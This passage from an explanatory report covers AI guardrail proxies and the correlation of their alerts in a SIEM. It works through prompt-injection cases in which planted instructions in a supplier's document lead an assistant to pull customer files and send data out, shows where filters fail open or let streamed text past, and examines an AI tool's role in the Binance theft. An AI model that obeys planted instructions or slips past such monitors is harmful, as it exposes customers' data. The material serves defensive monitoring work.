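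Those 2,000 messages would contain about 20 attacks, and the check would normally have caught 18 of them. If the messages have a separate label, the shop can find and inspect them after the server recovers. The inspection may reveal a disclosure before a customer complains, though it can't undo it.

Some products don't clearly distinguish a check that found nothing from one that failed to run. By default, OpenAI's library returns "false" in both cases, though a stricter setting raises an error if the check fails to run. Microsoft sends a normal success code with an unfiltered answer, so the application has to look for a separate error inside the response. Promptfoo warns that in Vertex AI, the absence of a block signal doesn't prove that Model Armor screened the answer. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* tells customers to enable logging if they want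 to see the screening results.

### Checks that finish after delivery

Asynchronous filtering removes the wait by delivering text before the check finishes. Neither AWS nor Microsoft does this by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes an asynchronous mode that sends each chunk immediately and blocks only the chunks that follow a detected violation. AWS doesn't support masking sensitive information in this mode.

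In the earlier example of a streamed answer, holding back the first ten tokens for a check delayed the first text by about 0.2 seconds. Asynchronous filtering would avoid that delay, but the customer could receive the whole answer before a warning arrives. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violation, and a 160-token answer has only about 640 characters.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and suggests the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools. It also advises applications to remove harmful text from the screen when a warning arrives. That helps if the text is merely offensive, but a customer who has read a stranger's address can remember it or may already have copied it, so the stranger bears the risk of giving the customer a faster answer. Removal is also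 impossible for a voice assistant once it has spoken the text.

Some gateways inspect streamed text even less. MuleSoft offers a policy that applies AWS's guardrails to prompts and non-streamed responses but not to streamed ones, so turning on streaming to make a chatbot feel faster could disable its outbound filter. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* inspects only input by default.

Late checks are more dangerous when a model can act. According to OpenAI's documentation for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, input checks run alongside the model by default, so the agent may already have used a tool when a check finds a problem. If a check takes 600 milliseconds and the model calls a refund tool after 400, the refund could go out 200 milliseconds before the check finishes.

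OpenAI lets developers finish the check before the model starts, which would delay the refund to 1,000 milliseconds. A compromise is to run the check and the model at the same time but hold any tool call until the check passes. The refund would then go out after 600 milliseconds, though the shop would still pay for some model calls that it later discards.

The input check may still miss an instruction that arrives later in a document or tool result. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to any tool that has side effects. The shop could run an order lookup during a check if the result stays inside the system until the check ends, but a refund or an email should wait because the shop may not be able to undo it.

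## What proxy alerts add when joined to other security records

An alert that arrives after a refund has gone out can still be useful if someone connects it to what happened next. The proxy's log rarely contains enough to make that connection. It can show that an assistant read a suspicious document, but the database log shows which customer files the application then opened, and the firewall log shows where the server sent data.

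### Events, alerts and incidents

An event is a single recorded action, such as a login, a prompt or a database query. An alert is a notice that one or more events match a rule and may need attention. An incident is an actual or probable breach of the organisation's security. One incident can produce hundreds of alerts, but most alerts don't belong to any incident.

Many organisations send their events and alerts to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects records from many sources, searches them and raises its own alerts. The people who review these alerts usually work in a security operations centre (SOC). Correlation means joining records from different systems that concern the same user, session or event.

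A proxy alert is isolated when records of identity, devices, data access or network traffic exist, but nobody can connect the alert to them. This differs from weak logging, where the other record doesn't exist.

Sending a proxy alert to a SIEM doesn't by itself connect it to other records. If the alert contains only a score and the session ID 7f3a, and no other system records that ID, an analyst can't find the user or files involved, even with all the logs in one place. A small company without a SIEM may have no isolated alerts, because its one administrator can look up the session in the application's log and see the customer, the files and any refund.

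The proxy's alert is valuable because the other systems may have recorded nothing unusual. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who persuades a chatbot to reveal another user's data. On the network, this looks like an ordinary successful request. It needs no malware or stolen password, so the usual security rules have nothing to detect.

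### How a second record changes the odds

Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests is an attack, and the proxy flags 90% of attacks and 1% of benign requests. In a million requests, it would flag 90 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 benign requests. Only about 0.9% of the 10,089 alerts would be real, and reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 840 hours.

Suppose that an unusual file query accompanies 50% of attacks and 1% of benign requests. Suppose also that, within each group, the query is equally common whether or not the proxy raises an alert. The query would then accompany 45 of the 90 real alerts and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so about 31% of the alerts with the query would be real.

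Working with odds gives the same result. An alert alone has odds of about 1 to 111 of being real. Multiplying by 50 gives about 1 to 2.2, or a probability of 31%. The last row of the table adds an unusual outbound transfer, with the same assumptions as for the query.

| Alerts that the team reviews | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All proxy alerts | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
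| Those with an unusual file query | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| Those with an unusual query and transfer | about 23 | about 1 | 96% |

A team that reviewed only alerts with an unusual query would find 45 of the 100 attacks instead of 90. Correlation is therefore better for deciding which alerts to read first than which to delete. An alert without an unusual query still has about a 0.5% chance of being real, and the team could review a sample of these alerts.

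### When both records have the same harmless cause

The 31% figure is too high if something harmless tends to produce both records. At the end of each month, for example, the shop's finance staff might paste long lists of instructions into an assistant and then have it open thousands of customer files. The proxy would flag the instructions and the database's log would show an unusual query, both from the same ordinary job.

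If such jobs produced an unusual query alongside 10% of the false alerts instead of 1%, the team would see 45 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so 4.3% would be real. If an unusual query accompanied half of the false alerts, as it does half of the real ones, the share would be 0.9% again, and the second record would not help the team tell real alerts from false ones.

Some security records only repeat the proxy alert they are joined to. If the SIEM marks a user as high-risk whenever the proxy raises an alert, an analyst will always find a high-risk user next to the alert and may mistake that rating for independent confirmation.

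Dependence can also help the team. The proxy may mainly detect clumsy attacks, which also tend to cause unusual queries. If an unusual query accompanied 80% of detected attacks and still only 1% of false alerts, 72 of 172 joined alerts (42%) would be real.

A team can estimate the effect of shared causes from alerts that analysts have dismissed. If about 3 of 300 dismissed alerts came with an unusual query, the 1% assumption is reasonable. If 30 did, the team should expect a result closer to 4% than 31%.

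### From a flagged document to an outbound transfer

Suppose an employee in the shop's purchasing department asks an internal assistant to compare suppliers' prices. The assistant retrieves a supplier's document that contains a planted instruction. The proxy is in shadow mode, so it flags the document but lets it through. Thirty-five seconds later, the assistant queries 2,400 customer files, which this employee has never needed. About two minutes after that, the server sends 40 megabytes to an address it has never contacted.

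Each event has a likely innocent explanation. The flag could be a false alarm, the query could be for a mailing list, and the transfer could be a backup to a new supplier. The sequence is much more suspicious, but the three systems record it in different terms:

| | Proxy | Customer database | Firewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the record | 14:02:10 UTC | 15:02:45 local time | 14:04:50 UTC |
| Who acted | Purchasing assistant, for employee 318 | An account that all the assistants share | Not recorded |
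| Machine | Name of the assistant's server | Internal address 10.0.4.17 | Internal address 10.0.4.17 |
| Trace identifier | 7f3a | 7f3a, if the application passes it on | Not recorded |
| Event | Flagged document, allowed | Query for 2,400 customer files | 40 MB sent to a new address |

### Shared identifiers

The trace identifier shared by every step of a request is the most reliable way to match proxy records with database records. Meghnagi and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte recommend tracing requests with a standard such as OpenTelemetry because a single attack can pass through several agents, searches and tools, and its purpose may not be apparent from any one of those events.

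The match fails if the application doesn't pass the identifier on. This can easily happen when an assistant puts a job in a queue and another program runs it later under a new trace. The database's log then shows only the shared account, which could have been acting for any employee.

A firewall handles network traffic and normally has no trace identifier, so the team has to match its records to proxy alerts by address and time. This requires a history of which server had each address, since cloud systems often reassign them. Even a correct match to a server may be weak evidence. If the server handled 200 conversations within a few minutes of a transfer recorded by the firewall, the transfer matches all 200 equally well.

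The shop can avoid this problem if the assistant sends data only through a tool that logs the destination and the trace identifier. An investigator could then match the tool's record to the firewall record by destination and time, and to the proxy record by trace identifier.

### Clocks and late records

If the proxy's clock ran 60 seconds fast, it would timestamp the flag 14:03:10, after the query that actually followed it. A rule that looks for a flag followed by a query would miss the sequence. A time-zone error would distort the timeline more. If the SIEM read the database's local time as UTC, the query would appear an hour after it happened.

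Synchronising all the clocks and recording every time in UTC fixes most of this. Within a trace, OpenTelemetry also records which step started which, so an analyst can recover the order even if the clocks disagree.

Records can also have correct timestamps but arrive late. Suppose the database sends its log to the SIEM every 15 minutes, while the rule runs every five minutes and searches the last five. A query record can then arrive after the rule has searched the period it belongs to, and the rule won't search that period again. The rule should therefore search a longer period on each run and discard any sequences it has already found.

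### Matching the fields

OpenTelemetry mainly describes how a request moves through software. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which AWS, Splunk and other companies announced in 2022, gives security records common names and categories, so a login has the same form whichever product recorded it. The shop could use OpenTelemetry to trace the assistant's steps, then convert the security-related records to OCSF and keep the trace identifier in each.

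Mistakes in the conversion can change what a record means. If the shop converts both "blocked" and "detected" to "alert", an analyst can't tell whether the planted instruction reached the model. Since OpenTelemetry has no separate field for a filter's decision, two teams may each add one under a different name. OpenTelemetry records timestamps in nanoseconds and OCSF uses milliseconds, so a timestamp copied without conversion is a million times too large.

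A common schema also doesn't make the values match. All three systems might have a field called "user", with an employee number in one, an email address in another and a shared account in the third. Someone has to link them in a table and update it when people join, leave or change jobs.

Vendors sell software that does part of this work. Soto's *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head* describes an add-on that converts logs from two AI gateways, Bifrost and LiteLLM, to shared fields in Splunk's SIEM. The listed fields cover the model, provider, cost, delay, tool calls and failures, but not the guardrail's decision. One of the article's charts does show that decision, so a buyer should check that the add-on captures it from their own gateway.

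### The detection rule

To catch this sequence, the shop might write a rule that raises an alert when the proxy allows a flagged document and, within ten minutes, the same trace contains a query for more than 100 customer files. A matching outbound transfer would make the alert more urgent.

The best time window for joining alerts to other records depends on how precisely the records match. A long window does little harm if the records share a trace identifier, but it soon fills with unrelated events if they share only a server. For example, if the server makes an unusual query for ordinary reasons about once every 100 minutes, a ten-minute window would contain one by coincidence about 10% of the time, while a 24-hour window would contain about 14.

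Some detection rules need records of events that didn't trigger an alert. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden rise in refusals followed by requests that succeed, which may mean that an attacker has found wording that works. A SIEM that receives only records of the requests the proxy blocked can't detect this pattern, because the successful requests are missing.

Scores below the alert threshold can also help. The document that led to the disclosure of customer 1177's details scored 0.31, too low to raise an alert. It would have been caught by a rule that flagged any score above 0.25 when the assistant also opened a file belonging to someone other than the customer in the conversation. This rule wouldn't catch most missed attacks if they score as low as those in Biswas's tests. A rule that used only database records to flag such lookups would catch them whatever the score.

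### Too many alerts, and too many copies

Many SIEM products charge by data volume, which encourages teams to send only alerts and leave out allowed requests. Teams can instead send a record of each allowed request with its identifiers, score and decision but no text. These records are much smaller, so they cost less to send, and they can still be joined to other security records.

Leaving the document's text out of an alert protects customers, but an analyst who sees only "document flagged" may close the alert for lack of evidence. The alert should therefore link to the stored document, and someone on every shift needs permission to open it.

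Apart from adding to alert volume, duplicates can make an attack seem more likely than it is. A proxy that checks a streamed answer in 16 chunks may raise several alerts about one answer, and a network fault may cause it to send the same alert twice. An automatic scoring system that treated two copies as independent findings, each 90 times as likely in an attack as in a benign request, would put the chance of an attack at about 45%, although the true figure would be 0.9%, the same as for a single alert.

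Grouping repeated alerts solves this, but the groups can be too broad. Suppose the SIEM shows one alert a day for "injection in a supplier's document" and hides the rest. The alert the analyst sees might come from a conversation in which nothing happened, while a hidden one came from the conversation that led to the transfer. The shop should group alerts by document but still list every trace that included the document, with those where customer files were opened at the top.

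### Who decides, and who hears about it

An analyst who receives the joined alert about the purchasing assistant can check within a few minutes what the document contained, whether the employee had asked for customer files, and whether the outside address belongs to a known supplier. If the answers are worrying, the analyst needs to limit the damage before finishing the investigation. Shutting down every assistant would be safe but expensive. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend preparing a way to withdraw an agent's access to one connected system within minutes, without reinstalling the application. Here the shop would cut off the assistant's access to customer files but still let it compare prices.

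They also advise checking what the compromised session could have reached, as well as what it did reach. If the assistant could also read payroll files, the investigation should cover those files.

Often the analyst has no authority to do any of this. According to Meghnagi and colleagues, an AI incident has at least four owners: the SOC, the team that runs the AI platform, the owner of the application, and the privacy or legal office. Without a prior agreement, the SOC may assume that a flagged prompt is the AI team's problem, while the AI team assumes that anything in the SIEM is the SOC's. CoSAI's framework includes a sample table of duties for organisations to adapt. In it, an incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and deciding to take a model offline, and an AI engineer carries out the shutdown. The shop should at least name one person, and a deputy, who can switch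 off the assistant at any hour.

Confirmed cases should then go back to the people who maintain the filter. CoSAI recommends using material from incidents to improve the AI system's training and the monitoring tools, including the SIEM. This feedback fails if the SOC closes a confirmed case without linking its ticket to the proxy's record, because the filter's owners can't find the document or the policy version. Any new rule still needs the usual tests on legitimate messages.

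The filter's owners should receive more than the confirmed alerts. Analysts can confirm an alert more easily when another record supports it, so few confirmed alerts will be for attacks that left no other trace. A filter trained only on confirmed alerts could become worse at catching the attacks that no other system can detect. Dismissed alerts are useful as benign examples, and the most useful examples are attacks that the proxy missed but another system caught.

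The shop can find many of these breaks by extending its regular test of the logs to the whole sequence. It could put a harmless test document in the assistant's search index, have a test account open invented customer files, and send a small file to an outside server it owns. If no joined alert reaches an analyst, the team can follow the records back to the step that failed.

### What tests have measured

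The case for joining proxy alerts to other records relies mostly on arguments like the calculation above. Soto writes that gateway logs, joined by a shared identifier, can show security teams an agent's whole path from request to action. That is plausible, but Soto gives no detection rate with or without the joined records, and Splunk sells the product. Meghnagi and colleagues also argue for tracing without testing it in an experiment.

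In *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, a framework published in September 2026, Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues built a filter for an AI model that reads SIEM alerts and recommends a response. Rules in Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, first check each log entry for known patterns and excessive length. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia, then uses a language model to judge the alert and, later, the recommendation. The paper includes a test, but it does not measure what proxy alerts add when joined to other security records.

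The researchers planted instructions in 20 alerts. The Wazuh rules caught 3 and the guardrail caught 18. With so few attacks, the guardrail's true detection rate on similar ones could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. The researchers don't report a false-positive rate. In the calculation above, that rate matters more than the detection rate because almost all of the 10,089 alerts came from benign requests.

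The prototype built by Gazani and colleagues processed each alert separately, so their test didn't measure correlation. They list this as a limitation because an attack spread over several alerts might get through. The prototype does send the guardrail's findings back to the SIEM. Each block produces a record with the reason, the check that triggered and details such as the source address, and Wazuh turns the record into a high-severity alert. An analyst can then search other logs for the same address, but the experiment didn't include that search or measure whether it led to better decisions.

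Comparing 31% with 0.9% exaggerates the benefit of correlation, because the team reviews 145 alerts in one case and 10,089 in the other. Raising the proxy's threshold until only 145 alerts remained would probably also increase the share that were real. A fair test would keep the analysts' workload equal by comparing the 145 alerts with the highest proxy scores to the 145 that rank highest after the join, on the same traffic with the same planted attacks. If the joined list contained more real attacks, the difference would measure what the other records added.

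### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. The attack took five months and involved several employees' computers, so it is a good case for asking which records someone would have had to join. That question applies whether or not a proxy inspected the AI tool's traffic.

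| Date | What happened | Where it could leave a record | What could link it to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team downloads a tampered developer tool | Malware alert on the engineer's computer | The colleagues and systems that the engineer's files mention |
| September | Another engineer begins interviews with a fake employer and later downloads a coding test that contains malware | New program on that engineer's computer | The engineer's account and device |
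| 20 October | The attackers use that computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems | The AI tool's log; new logins and programs on the developers' systems | The person and device behind each request to the AI tool |
| 29 October | The attackers use stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves wallet transactions | Use of the credentials; requests to the service; withdrawals | The account and device behind each request |

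Binance detected the June infection and responded in the normal way, by replacing the engineer's computer and resetting their credentials. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer worked on and with whom. To connect the June infection with what happened in September, someone would have had to treat the engineer's colleagues as likely targets and watch their computers more closely for months.

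This is easier to see in hindsight. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea in 2026. Adding ten colleagues to a watch list for each threat would have put up to 570 people on it, and most of their alerts would have been false. With logs kept for only 30 days, the June records would also have been gone long before October.

The September record might not have existed. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal of the security company Cybore says that an employee who runs a suspicious file during a job interview has a reason not to report it, because doing so would reveal the job search. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone for such a report. A report from the employee would have been a better link than any log entry.

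The best opportunity was probably on 20 October, nine days before the theft. If an analyst could see that requests to the AI tool came from one engineer's computer, and that two other developers' systems changed soon afterwards, they would have had good reason to ask that engineer about it. Joining these records works only if the tool's log identifies the person and device behind each request. If the tool acted under its own account, the developers' systems would have recorded the tool's name, which might have looked routine.

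A proxy on the AI tool's traffic might have added little. It can catch a request whose text looks malicious, but attackers who control an engineer's computer can make requests the engineer might have made. Identity and device records would then be more useful than the text. Segal also says none of the other steps required a model, and mentions a deployment permission that was too broad. If that is right, a narrower permission might have stopped the theft without joining alerts to other records.

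On 29 October, the attackers emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to other currencies. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, describes the company's response, which included suspending deposits and withdrawals. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*, reports that the company also rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials. An analyst who needs half an hour to read an alert can't stop a four-minute theft, so an alert this late is useful only if a system can respond to it automatically, at least by delaying the withdrawals.

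### Limiting what an automated response can do

Some companies have a language model read alerts and choose the response. This is dangerous if the model can run any command, because text in a log can mislead it. Limiting the model to a fixed set of actions is safer.

In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, the model chooses an action from a fixed list and supplies its target, such as the address to block, but it can't write commands. The actions are blocking a network address, stopping a process, quarantining or deleting a file, disabling a user, and running a script that the operators have prepared. Ordinary software then checks that the action is on the list, that the target has the right format, and that the finished command uses only permitted programs and contains no forbidden characters. The system also limits how many actions it takes in each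 cycle and how soon it can repeat one.

The researchers tested this design with 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and the model proposed 41 actions. It correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. Once it proposed stopping a process but gave the wrong target, in a format the software would have rejected. In the other four cases it proposed blocking an address when it should have disabled the account the attacker was using, so the attacker could have returned from another address.

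The system held all 41 actions for a person to approve and carried out none, so nobody learned what the mistakes would have done on a working network. Restricting the model to a fixed set of actions also doesn't stop it from choosing the wrong target, because the software can reject only targets that are badly formed. If the model proposed blocking the address of the shop's payment company, the software would accept the proposal, since the action is on the list and the address is valid. The shop therefore also needs a list of addresses and accounts that no automated response may touch.

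Speed is also a constraint. The guardrail around the model raised detection of planted instructions from 25% to 94.5% on 200 malicious log entries, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary ones. But it raised the median time per call from 0.3 seconds to 14. Putting a smaller model in front cut this to 0.2 seconds, but detection fell to 58%. In the simulated attacks, a proposal took 19 to 58 seconds to appear. That would be fast enough to stop a four-minute theft only if someone were ready to approve the proposal at once, or if the system could take some mild actions without approval.

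The odds from the base-rate example help decide which actions those should be. Acting on an alert makes sense if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the odds that the alert is real, exceeds the harm of acting on a false one. For a proxy alert alone, with odds of 1 to 111, an attack would have to do more than 111 times as much harm as a mistaken response. When the alert is joined to an unusual file query, that ratio falls to 2.2. Delaying a 40-megabyte transfer for ten minutes would do the shop very little harm, so the system could do it automatically on the joined alert. Disabling employee 318's account for a day would do more harm, and if the instruction came from a supplier's document, it would also punish someone who had only asked about prices.
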